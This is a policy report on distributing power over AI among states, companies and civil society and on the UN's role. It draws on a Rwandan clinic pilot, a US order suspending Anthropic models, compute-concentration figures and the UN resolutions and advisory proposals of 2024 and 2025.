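# Distributing power over AI between states, companies and civil society: the role of the United Nations

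## What power over AI is, and what the United Nations can do about it

Power over artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to build AI systems, set the rules for them and collect what they earn. A few companies in the United States and China hold most of this power. They train nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and most other countries use what those companies sell or publish. The United Nations (UN) acknowledges in its overview page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the benefits have so far gone mainly to a few strong companies and countries. UN member states agreed to work on the problem in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement of September 2024. UN bodies have since become the main place where governments argue about how to spread AI more widely.

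### Foreign models in Rwandan clinics

Rwanda has one health worker for every 1,000 patients, a quarter of the recommended number, according to the Associated Press's *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026). In January 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, and the Gates Foundation, a charity, chose to start a pilot there. Under the plan in OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the two will put $50 million in money, technology and support into 1,000 African clinics by 2028. A month later Rwanda's government signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic promised to support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths, and to provide training, as well as credits that let government programmers use Claude over the internet.

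The help could be very valuable. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and put them to local clinicians and five language models. Expert graders scored the answers to about 500 of the questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. All five models scored higher than the clinicians, and Google's Gemini-2 averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. A doctor's answer cost $5.43, while a model's cost less than half a cent. However, the graders seem to have favoured the models' longer and more structured answers, and the test used single written questions, so it does not show whether patients would fare better.

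Rwanda also has more resources of its own than the term "recipient country" implies. In the talk *AI, compute, and power*, Remera (2026), director of the health ministry's National Health Intelligence Center, says that 78% of health facilities have electronic records and that the country has a national data centre and a privacy law. A Rwandan company, Digital Umuganda, built the software that transcribed the health workers' spoken Kinyarwanda for the study by Rutunda and colleagues.

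Outsiders can download and run two of the five models in that study, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B. These two scored lowest in English, and Meditron's answers in Kinyarwanda were unusable. The other three run only where their owners allow. Checking a model is also expensive. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that reviewing one answer per health worker per working day would cost Rwanda over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of their own grading costs.

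Keeping data in the country does not change this. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned Rwandan trial that would store recordings of consultations on a server in Kigali but analyse the transcripts with GPT-4, whose parameters OpenAI has never published. Many African health systems lack even a local server. *Beyond Training*, a study of investment in African health informatics, reports that outside partners frequently host these systems' data or analysis platforms abroad.

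Rwanda also doesn't decide whether a model stays available. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company switched both models off for all customers because it saw no other way to comply. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so the order may not have affected any Rwandan clinics. But Rwanda's health ministry had no part in the US government's order or Anthropic's response.

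### Benefits, capability and decision power

People often speak of "access to AI" as if it were one good. The Rwandan case contains at least three.

Benefits are the income, services and knowledge that AI produces, whoever controls it. Capability means the chips, data, models and skilled people that let a country or organisation build, adapt, test and run AI itself. The AI divide is the gap between countries in capability, including the capability to govern AI. Decision power is the ability to determine how AI is built, released and governed. A government that is consulted but has no part in the decision lacks this power.

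Benefits, capability and decision power can each spread without the other two. A clinic can give better advice with a model that nobody in the country could build or inspect, and a cash payment out of AI profits would raise incomes in a country with no data centres. Capability can also spread alone. If Rwanda ran an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) on its own computing power, or compute, no foreign order could switch off its copy. But Rwanda would still have no say in what the developer trained next, or whether the developer published it. And if a treaty required a majority of states to approve each frontier model before release, a country with no AI chips would hold real decision power, perhaps for years before any of its clinics improved.

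Being able to develop AI does not guarantee income from it. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that the machine learning behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities. By 2022, companies were releasing almost all significant new models.

Decision power also has layers. Remera said that the ministry's data stays in its own systems and that the ministry defines the questions, which gives Rwanda a real say over how it uses AI. *Digital sovereignty in public health* (D'Agostino, Haddad and colleagues, 2026) describes digital sovereignty in terms of this layer, as the capacity to govern digital services under one's own law, whatever the technology. It also advises countries to manage the risk of relying too heavily on any one provider. Remera thinks the most important issue in such partnerships is who sets the terms. Those terms can cover data, purposes and price, but they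 cannot bind a third government with legal authority over the supplier.

### States, companies and civil society

States have law, territory and money. Territory matters because every data centre, chip factory and head office is inside some country's borders and subject to its courts. Companies have the models, the chips and most of the people who understand them. Civil society, meaning organisations that are neither government nor business, provides scrutiny and speaks for people whom states and companies may overlook. These organisations differ widely in resources. The Gates Foundation can pay for a programme in 1,000 clinics, while most rights groups can only publish and persuade. None of these organisations has a formal vote at the UN.

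Scholars disagree about which group has the most power. Chesterman argues that the most important divide may be between the public and private sectors rather than between East and West or North and South, because AI is moving economic and political power away from governments. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that states still control international negotiations. Many AI processes are multi-stakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society and experts can take part alongside governments, but governments make the final decisions on the agenda, the text and what happens afterwards.

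The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear, because Natorski describes who writes international commitments, nearly all of them non-binding, while Chesterman describes who controls the technology. Chesterman's view does need amending in light of the June order, though. Most governments may have lost power, but the one with jurisdiction over Anthropic took two models off the world market in an evening.

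Wealthy countries noticed the US suspension of Anthropic models. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's dependence on American companies in health, education and security had become a critical vulnerability. The minister who replied spoke of the need for sovereign AI capabilities. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, had warned months earlier that a US order could shut down services the country relies on, and members of parliament took up the point in April. When civil society does influence policy, it does so in roughly this way, by raising an issue early and waiting for someone with a vote to adopt it.

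### The UN's legal tools

The UN has several legal instruments, and they differ above all in whom they can bind.

The General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states. Under the Charter of 1945, the UN's founding treaty, no member has a veto and each has one vote, so Rwanda's counts as much as that of the United States. Important questions, including the budget, need a two-thirds majority of those voting, and other questions need a simple majority. But the Assembly's resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, which states can legally ignore. Article 2 of the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, and most governments would say that regulating their own software companies is one. Better World Campaign's *UN System, Explained* (2025) says Assembly resolutions still carry political and moral weight because every country takes part.

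The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It can create new bodies, approve the budget and divide the costs among the members, and a member that falls two years behind on its payments can lose its vote. A majority of small states can therefore set up an AI body even if a large state objects, but they cannot make that state hand over chips, models or secrets.

The Security Council can issue orders that all UN members have agreed, under Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out. It can tell them to cut economic relations or communications with a country, but only after finding a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Soft law* counts only resolutions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers these situations, as binding. Such a resolution needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members and no veto from the five permanent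 ones: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since the United States and China both hold a veto, the Council cannot bind either of the two countries where the leading AI companies are based without that country's consent.

Treaties bind only the states that join them. They can provide for inspections, compulsory payments and penalties, which a resolution cannot, but the state whose signature matters most may stay out or negotiate weaker terms. The political thinker Verity Harding sees the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 as an encouraging precedent and calls AI a similarly blank sheet for global rules. Chesterman, reviewing her book, thinks this is an exaggeration, and it is hard to disagree, because AI already has owners, customers and a growing body of national law.

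Much of the UN's daily work happens outside these organs. Better World Campaign's *UN, Explained* counts more than 30 affiliated organisations, programmes, funds and specialised agencies, each with its own members, leadership and budget. Two of the agencies matter most for AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and writes technical standards, which are mostly voluntary unless a government or buyer requires them. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, wrote a framework on the ethics of AI that its member states adopted in 2021. The framework later served as the basis for a General Assembly resolution on safe AI, so an agency's text can influence the General Assembly, though this gives the text no legal force.

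The last option is a voluntary fund. Member states must pay their share of the UN's regular budget, but governments, companies and charities choose whether and how much to give to a voluntary fund, and often what the money is for. The Global Fund for AI that the Secretary-General has proposed would be one. Such a fund can start work without the agreement of unwilling states, but it can also easily run out of money.

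### What "equitable" can mean

Nearly everyone in this debate wants AI to be shared equitably, but they use "equitably" to mean at least four different demands. Each party tends to favour the demand that suits its interests.

Equal voice means that each state has the same say, whatever its size or wealth. The UN Charter's principle of sovereign equality supports it, and governments with a vote but few AI chips have the most to gain from it. But it does not give people an equal say, because Rwanda, with about 14 million inhabitants, has one vote, the same as India, with some 1.4 billion.

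Another is a guaranteed minimum below which no country should fall. Development agencies tend to think in these terms, and company access programmes fit them well, such as the 2,000 Claude licences for teachers in Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda. A minimum does not limit how far above it other countries can be. It may also have to start with electricity and internet access, since Chesterman notes that 750 million people lack stable electricity and more than two billion are offline.

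Aid donors and health officials more often argue that those with the greatest need should get the largest shares. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, leans towards this view when he warns that AI without guardrails could do the most harm to the most vulnerable people. But whoever measures need gains a good deal of decision power.

Dividing power over AI according to contribution suits the companies, and the states that host them, because they paid for the research and the data centres. But poorer countries can argue that they contribute too. Rutunda and colleagues point out that computing hardware uses tantalum from Rwanda, and that companies often employ low-paid workers in poorer regions to help train their models. Remera warns of tools trained on data that leaves Africa and is used to create value elsewhere. If minerals, labour and data count as contributions, the dispute becomes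 how much each is worth.

These demands can produce very different results. Suppose a fund has $100 million for two equally poor countries, one with a million people and the other with nine million. If the money is divided by need, they get $10 million and $90 million. If each is guaranteed at least $20 million, $60 million remains to be divided. If the money is divided by contribution, the split depends on who supplied money, data or labour. Equal voice gives each government one vote on the split but does not determine what it should be.

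The UN has never settled on a single meaning of distributing power. For example, Article 23 of the United Nations Charter requires the General Assembly to weigh both a country's contribution and "equitable geographical distribution" when it elects the ten non-permanent members of the Security Council.

### Four questions for any mechanism

Whichever meaning a proposal adopts, four questions help to tell whether it would shift any power: who gives up what, who receives it, who decides, and what makes the strong comply when they could decline.

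Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic can serve as a trial run. The company gives ministries, teachers and public-sector programmers licences, credits and staff time, but gives up no control over its models. The two sides choose projects together, but Anthropic alone decides what its models are and when to retire them, subject to orders from the US government. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which normally creates no legally enforceable duties, so for its three-year term Rwanda depends on Anthropic's goodwill and concern for its reputation.

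## Why markets and national politics do not spread power over AI by themselves

If Rwanda's government became unhappy with Anthropic, it could switch suppliers, but most of the alternatives are also American or Chinese, and nearly all depend on the same few chip manufacturers. Competition may eventually reduce this dependence, or governments may negotiate better terms among themselves. The UN would have little reason to get involved if either were likely to happen soon.

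### How concentrated AI is

The UN's main figures are in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026. The panel, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly created in 2025, took most of the numbers from other researchers.

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of chips that work together on one site. China had 15% and the rest of the world 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models. At several steps in the supply chain, one company has at least 80% of the world market. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures those chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of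 the chips for AI.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, calculated the compute shares from company announcements, supercomputer rankings and web searches. Their data cover an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so the "500 largest known" clusters may be quite different from the 500 largest. The figures describe March 2025, and Epoch AI, which hosts the dataset, has since marked it as deprecated. China's share is especially uncertain. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little about its computing infrastructure. Pilz and colleagues still consider the split between countries broadly right because they could check it against other data.

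The model counts and the 91% figure come from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. They depend on someone's judgement of which models are notable, and they count a small specialised model the same as a frontier model. The supply-chain shares come from *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (2025), a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries.

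A newer estimate, made with a different method, is similar. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs and production records suggest that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The Chinese figure is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

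### A concentration index for compute

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100.

For the known clusters, the American share adds 75² = 5,625 points to the index and the Chinese share adds 15² = 225, for a total of 5,850. The remaining 10% adds 100 points if one country has all of it and almost nothing if many countries share it, so the index is between 5,850 and 5,950. The 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

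The comparison stretches the index beyond its purpose. Authorities use the index for companies that compete for the same customers, but the comparison treats the United States as a single company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with one another even when their data centres are in the same American state.

Measuring shares by owner gives a different result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google has about 25% of the world's AI compute and all Chinese companies together have just over 5%. According to Epoch AI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If Google had 25% and the other four had 11.5% each, the five would contribute about 1,150 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of percentage shares. Smaller owners would add a little more, and unequal shares among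 the four would also raise the total.

| What the shares measure | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Location of known clusters, March 2025 | US 75%, China 15%, others 10% | 5,850–5,950 |
| Destination of AI compute since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10%, others about 18% | 5,300–5,600 |
| Origin of notable models, 2025 | US 55%, China 33%, others 12% | 4,100–4,300 |
| Ownership of AI compute, end of 2025 | Google about 25%, four other US companies about 46%, Chinese companies about 5% | about 1,200, if the four are equal |

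The same industry can therefore look extremely concentrated or fairly competitive, depending on whether one counts governments or owners. A business comparing cloud prices should care most about the number of owners, but a health ministry worried about losing its service should care more about the number of governments that could cut it off, because one US government order can bind all five American owners.

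The index also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use to train and run their models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which the ownership figures leave out. Journalists sometimes confuse where compute is located with who controls it. The Scientific Panel wrote that three-quarters of the compute in the known clusters "was located in" the United States, but The Next Web reported in *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern the technology is closing* (2026) that the country "controls" it.

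The index also does not measure the power to block others. The Netherlands and Taiwan are in the last 10% of the cluster figures, but the United States could not get most of its leading chips without ASML and TSMC.

### How markets concentrate AI

Power over AI becomes concentrated first because of the cost of entry. The leading AI supercomputer of 2019, at a US government laboratory, cost about $200 million. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a 200,000-chip machine owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which cost an estimated $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues find that the price of the leading machines has roughly doubled every year and would reach $200 billion by 2030 if the trend continued. A developer has to buy or rent this kind of computing power before its new model has any customers.

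Few public institutions can keep up with companies. Companies' share of the compute in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and the most expensive government machines cost only $600 million each. Researchers can rent chips, but universities usually can't afford more than a few thousand, even for a short time. Skilled people have also moved to industry. Chesterman notes that about 70% of new AI PhDs now go there, up from about 20% two decades ago.

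Economies of scale also help large companies, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model over all its users. If a model costs $1 billion to develop, a company with 500 million users can recover the money with $2 from each. A company that served only Rwanda would need about $71 from each of the country's 14 million people. A large user base also produces data and feedback that can improve the next model, and it gives the company a reputation that a newcomer lacks.

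Revenue then pays for more compute, which produces better models and attracts more customers. The United Nations panel reports that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026. Over the same period, yearly capital spending by the largest American cloud and internet companies rose from roughly $150 billion to a projected $770 billion. The AI companies' revenue is about a tenth of that spending. Much of the money must therefore come from older businesses, such as advertising and ordinary cloud services, and from investors who expect AI to pay off later. A newcomer without a profitable older business has to persuade investors to take the whole risk.

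Control of chips and cloud services strengthens the companies that are already ahead. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, at 90% in 2023 and the three largest cloud providers' combined share of the cloud market at 74%. Google designs its own chips, rents out computing power, trains models and puts them into products that billions of people already use. Such a company can favour its own models, bundle them with other services and make it expensive for customers to leave. It may also rent computing power to its competitors, as Google does to Anthropic.

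AI may now be adding to the leaders' advantage. Developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, and the panel cites Google's chief executive as saying that AI generates 75% of new code. If a developer keeps its strongest model for itself or a few partners, everyone else has to use weaker tools. The OECD warns that such selective access could favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

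Investors compare what customers can pay with the cost of serving them, which gives them little reason to build AI capability in poor countries. Data centres need reliable electricity, suitable sites and clear law. A country that lacks these is expensive to build in, and its customers have less to spend. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Should Not Be This Way* (2024) describes a developer choosing between the wealthy markets of the United States and western Europe and a market such as Romania, which fits her values better but offers less certain returns. A small language community in the Sahel has little chance of attracting investment if even Romania, an EU member, is a doubtful prospect.

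This last step is based more on reasoning about incentives than on measured returns, but AI's coverage of languages is consistent with it. People speak more than 7,000 languages. According to the panel, over 1,000 of them now have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion in AI, but developers and evaluators work with only a small fraction, so for many languages the obstacle seems to be money more than technology.

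An AI service can be valuable to the public even if it earns investors little. Cheap, good answers like those in the Rwandan study of health workers' questions are worth a great deal to a clinic, but a company that earns a fraction of a cent per answer has little reason to build a data centre in Kigali.

### Why governments do not correct it

Governments could counter these market forces with subsidies, competition law, public computing centres or conditions on trade. The most powerful governments have reasons not to do so abroad, and less powerful ones struggle to do so alone.

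Much of the value of an AI lead is relative. Military and intelligence agencies benefit from having better systems than their rivals, and lose that benefit if everyone has the same ones. A government that wants to share a technology may still fear that a rival will take it and give nothing back. The United States has used its position in chip design and chip-making equipment to restrict exports to China. Pilz and colleagues point out that it could also block chips for foreign projects that threatened its lead, which they expected in 2025 to last at least another six years. China has the same incentive to restrict access wherever it is ahead.

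The countries without an advantage far outnumber those with one, and between them they have customers, minerals, data and votes, but acting together is difficult. The UN panel cites a finding by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack technical staff who understand the latest models well enough to adapt the rules to them.

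Better information would not remove the problem, because a separate deal can still tempt each government. Suppose ten similar countries are negotiating with one AI company. Any one of them can sign alone and receive $10 million in computing credits. If all ten hold out, each gets $20 million, but if even one signs early, the rest get nothing. Holding out makes sense for a government only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all nine others will too. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 93% sure of each one, since 0.93 to the ninth power is roughly 0.5. An election in any of the ten countries could create enough doubt to make the others sign.

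Real negotiations are less rigid than this, and a regional bloc with a binding agreement could change the likely outcome. So far, wealthier states have mostly acted alone. France, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have all started national AI infrastructure projects. Most are small compared with the leading American clusters, and they still depend on chips whose supply the United States could restrict.

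Companies can also resist regulation by moving elsewhere, or by suggesting that they might. Chesterman writes that most states outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation abroad. The threat is less convincing against the United States, since a data centre cannot easily move and an American company remains subject to American law. It is much more convincing against a small country that imports AI. If Rwanda demanded the right to inspect Anthropic's models, Anthropic could leave and lose almost no revenue.

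Companies can also influence the rules from within. The OECD warns that dominant companies could shape regulation through lobbying and conflicts of interest, especially when the public cannot see what they are doing. Officials often need companies' help to understand the technology they are supposed to regulate, because ministries lack the expertise. Chesterman finds that when governments have tried to apply existing competition and copyright law to technology companies, the companies' lawyers have badly outmatched the governments' lawyers.

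He describes the result as a mismatch between leverage and interest. The governments that could constrain the leading companies gain the most from those companies' success, while the governments with the strongest reasons to want change have little to bargain with.

### The case that markets spread AI unaided

A sceptic of UN schemes can accept nearly everything above and still think it matters little. Few countries make aircraft engines, but nearly all have air travel. On this view, a technology's spread is best measured by how many people use it and what they pay, and AI is doing very well by that measure.

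More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations panel. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households and the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring a billion people online. No UN body organised AI's growth, and companies did not need UN subsidies to offer free chatbots.

Prices have also fallen quickly. The OECD's index of what customers pay for language models of a given quality dropped by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half every year.

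The leading developers also face competition, and the market does not look like a secure monopoly. The number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks grew from 9 to 47 over the same period, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. The OECD also counts the developers whose models offer the best performance available at their price. There were two three years ago and there are eight now, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months.

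A government or company that downloads an open-weight model can keep sensitive data at home, and a foreign order cannot shut down its copy. Open development also lowers the cost of entry for new companies and forces the owners of closed models to cut their prices.

Countries that import AI can gain a great deal from it. The OECD expects that those with weak AI industries could become more productive and develop more competitive businesses that use the technology. Patients, farmers and pupils who benefit from better clinics, farms and schools may not care where the model came from. An attempt to redistribute control could even harm them if it discouraged the investment that is making AI better and cheaper. The OECD cautions that early intervention may hamper innovation, though it adds that waiting too long may allow concentration to become permanent.

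This is a strong case, especially for consumer products, and anyone proposing a UN scheme should have to show that it would do better than falling prices. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) also credits markets with the rapid uptake of consumer AI, but gives reason to doubt that markets alone can meet the demands of fairness, partly because advanced AI could disrupt ordinary markets or create new inequalities.

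### Access without influence

The worldwide total does not show how unevenly AI use has spread. The United Nations panel finds that the global South lags far behind the global North in adopting AI. Lower prices do not help people who are still offline.

A lower price per token may not make AI cheaper to use. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and developers charge for each one. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% but a task needs 20 times as many tokens, the bill is four times as high. The customer gets more work for the money, but the OECD thinks the effective cost of using AI could rise for organisations that rely on it heavily. Poorer countries might then be able to afford only chatbots, while richer ones use teams of agents.

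Access also does little good without people and institutions that can use it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that "AI will not close divides by itself." In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved thousands from preventable blindness, but only because an existing care network could treat them.

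The Scientific Panel distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to influence its development. That capacity includes computing infrastructure, skilled people, and a government that can understand and regulate the technology. The panel warns in its United Nations report that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access but lose practical control over standards, safeguards and how well the systems fit local needs.

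Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. A scam in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile money service that an American safety team has never tested. Users there can complain or switch models, but they cannot make the developer test for such scams. Their governments usually see only the safety data that the company chooses to share.

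Competition gives customers some influence. A ministry that can choose among eight good suppliers can ask for a lower price, better support for its language or stricter terms on data. This is probably the most important way markets spread power over decisions. But customers can get only what a supplier will accept to win the contract, so competition helps a large buyer such as India more than a small one such as Rwanda. The vast majority of leading models also come from the United States or China, and switching between two American companies does not protect a customer from an order by the US government.

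Open-weight models spread more capability than subscriptions do, because local engineers can run and adapt them. But the engineers still need chips or a cloud account, and they usually cannot reproduce the model because its developer has not released the training data and methods. Publishing the weights also creates a risk, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its protections against misuse.

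Competition can also increase in one part of the industry while power becomes more concentrated in another. The number of model developers grew fivefold between early 2024 and early 2026, while the five largest American owners of compute increased their share of the world total during 2024 and 2025. Many of the new developers presumably rent compute from those owners. Countries that import AI benefit from competition between models, but the OECD expects them to receive only a small part of the profits from developing AI. They also remain exposed to price rises, export controls and interruptions of service.

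McNeil (2026) argues in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that spreading AI and reducing its concentration are different goals, and that the UN often treats them as one. The Scientific Panel warns about the power of a few companies, but it also recommends that countries attract private investment in AI infrastructure. A country that followed this advice and had a domestic company build its data centre would have more AI capability, but perhaps no more control, because it could still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud software and OpenAI's models.

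McNeil's criticism applies most clearly to programmes that measure success by the number of users or the value of donated credits. It applies less to education, because an engineer who learns to train and test models on foreign equipment keeps those skills when the supplier leaves. However, she may leave to work for the companies that own the equipment, since they can usually offer her a higher salary.

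## What the UN's advisers proposed and what governments adopted

In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on sharing the benefits of AI, one led by the United States and the other by China, the two countries that dominate the field. The same year, experts appointed by the Secretary-General proposed new UN institutions for this purpose. Governments then negotiated until August 2025 over which to create and how strong to make them.

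### An American resolution and a Chinese one

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. In the resolution, governments resolved to bridge the AI divide and called on one another to help poorer countries with infrastructure, skills, compute and money. They also encouraged many safety measures, such as testing systems before release, letting outsiders report faults and labelling AI-generated content. In the firmest sentence, they called on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in line with human rights law.

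China's resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), followed on 1 July. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. The resolution is almost entirely about capability. It encourages richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and help with national AI strategies, and says all states should have equal opportunities to design and use AI. It mentions human rights and safety in general terms, but has none of the American text's detail on testing and labelling, and no call to stop using systems that violate rights.

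Both resolutions favour a "non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the occasion to criticise an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI, so his government may take the phrase to mean that countries should not impose such restrictions. The United States could presumably accept the phrase because it imposed no obligations.

Neither resolution created a body or a fund, named a sum of money or covered military AI. Both support the transfer of technology only "on mutually agreed terms", so whoever owns a model or a chip design can refuse to share it. *Global Digital Compact* (2025), published by the South Centre, a think tank run by developing countries, describes the two resolutions as the UN's first truly global efforts towards regulating AI. "Regulating" overstates what they do, since they only make recommendations, but the United States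 and China did agree in writing that the AI divide was a problem.

### Seven recommendations and no new agency

The proposals for institutions came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres formed in October 2023. Its members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, but spoke for themselves rather than for their employers. They held 18 workshops with more than 500 experts and received over 250 written submissions.

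The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, the same number that the UN's trade and development body had counted. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. The choice of initiatives partly explains this result, since those countries make up the G7 and one of the initiatives was a G7 statement. But 48 of the 54 African countries had joined none of the initiatives, not even the declarations from the international AI safety summits.

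Three of the advisers' seven recommendations were about knowledge and rules:

- A scientific panel would publish a yearly report, quarterly digests on neglected uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.
- A policy dialogue would bring governments and others together twice a year, partly to share information about AI incidents that had overwhelmed national agencies.
- A standards exchange would keep a register of technical standards and definitions. The main international standards bodies had published 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but had no agreed meaning for terms such as "fairness" and "safety".

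Another three proposals were about capability. A network of training centres would give researchers access to teachers, compute and data that their countries lacked. A global fund would help to pay for this and guarantee a minimum level of capability, though the advisers thought it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest struggle to get. A data framework would set common principles for training data and provide template contracts for sharing it. It would also support data trusts, in which trustees control access to data on behalf of the people it belongs to.

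The seventh recommendation was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six.

The advisers considered going further and proposing an international agency with powers to monitor AI developers, verify what they reported and enforce rules. But the consultations persuaded them that nobody had yet made the case for such an agency, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also wanted proposals that the UN could carry out within about a year. They left the option open, writing that AI might need "harder functions" such as verification and enforcement if the risks became more acute.

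The advisers had therefore made concessions to governments before negotiations began. None of the seven recommendations would have required a company or a state to give anything up.

### What governments kept

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, the same month the advisers' final report came out. They had negotiated most of the text before they saw the report, so the Compact does not show how they judged it. But the Compact's drafts already contained several of the same ideas, which diplomats weakened over the summer.

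Governments departed most clearly from the advisers' proposals on the Global Fund for AI. Under the 26 June draft of the UN's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), they would have asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to establish the fund and report on progress within 12 months. In the adopted version, reproduced on the UN's progress page *Objective 5.9*, they asked him only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the advisers' fund proposal into account. The page now lists this commitment as completed because Guterres has submitted a report on the options.

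The proposal on data governance changed in a similar way. Under the June draft, two diplomats would have started talks on international arrangements for data, possibly including liability for its misuse. In the final text, governments gave the subject to a working group of an existing UN commission. They also replaced a commitment to establish a digital office with a request for a proposal. The UN later set up the office as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but it covers digital technology in general, not only AI. In July 2026 it announced joint work with the African Telecommunications Union on AI skills and public digital systems, according to the UN's *News and Resources*.

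Even the heading of the AI section in the UN's *Global Digital Compact* became milder. The April 2024 draft aimed to "govern" emerging technologies. The May draft aimed to "strengthen international governance" of them, and the version governments adopted replaced "strengthen" with "enhance". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact* attributes the growing vagueness to the search for broad diplomatic agreement.

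One change, by contrast, widened participation in the AI dialogue. The June draft described it as a meeting of member states that would receive "inputs" from others. The adopted Compact opened it to governments "and all relevant stakeholders", so companies and civil society can take part but not vote.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which set up the scientific panel and the dialogue. The table compares the advisers' recommendations with both texts.

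| Advisers' recommendation | Global Digital Compact (2024) | Resolution 79/325 (2025) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel with yearly, quarterly and urgent reports | Commitment to create it | 40 members, one yearly report, shorter briefs if the panel wants them | Adopted in narrower form |
| Policy dialogue twice a year | Commitment to start it | Once a year, for up to two days | Adopted, half as often |
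| Standards exchange | Appeal to standards bodies to cooperate | No exchange | Weakened to an appeal |
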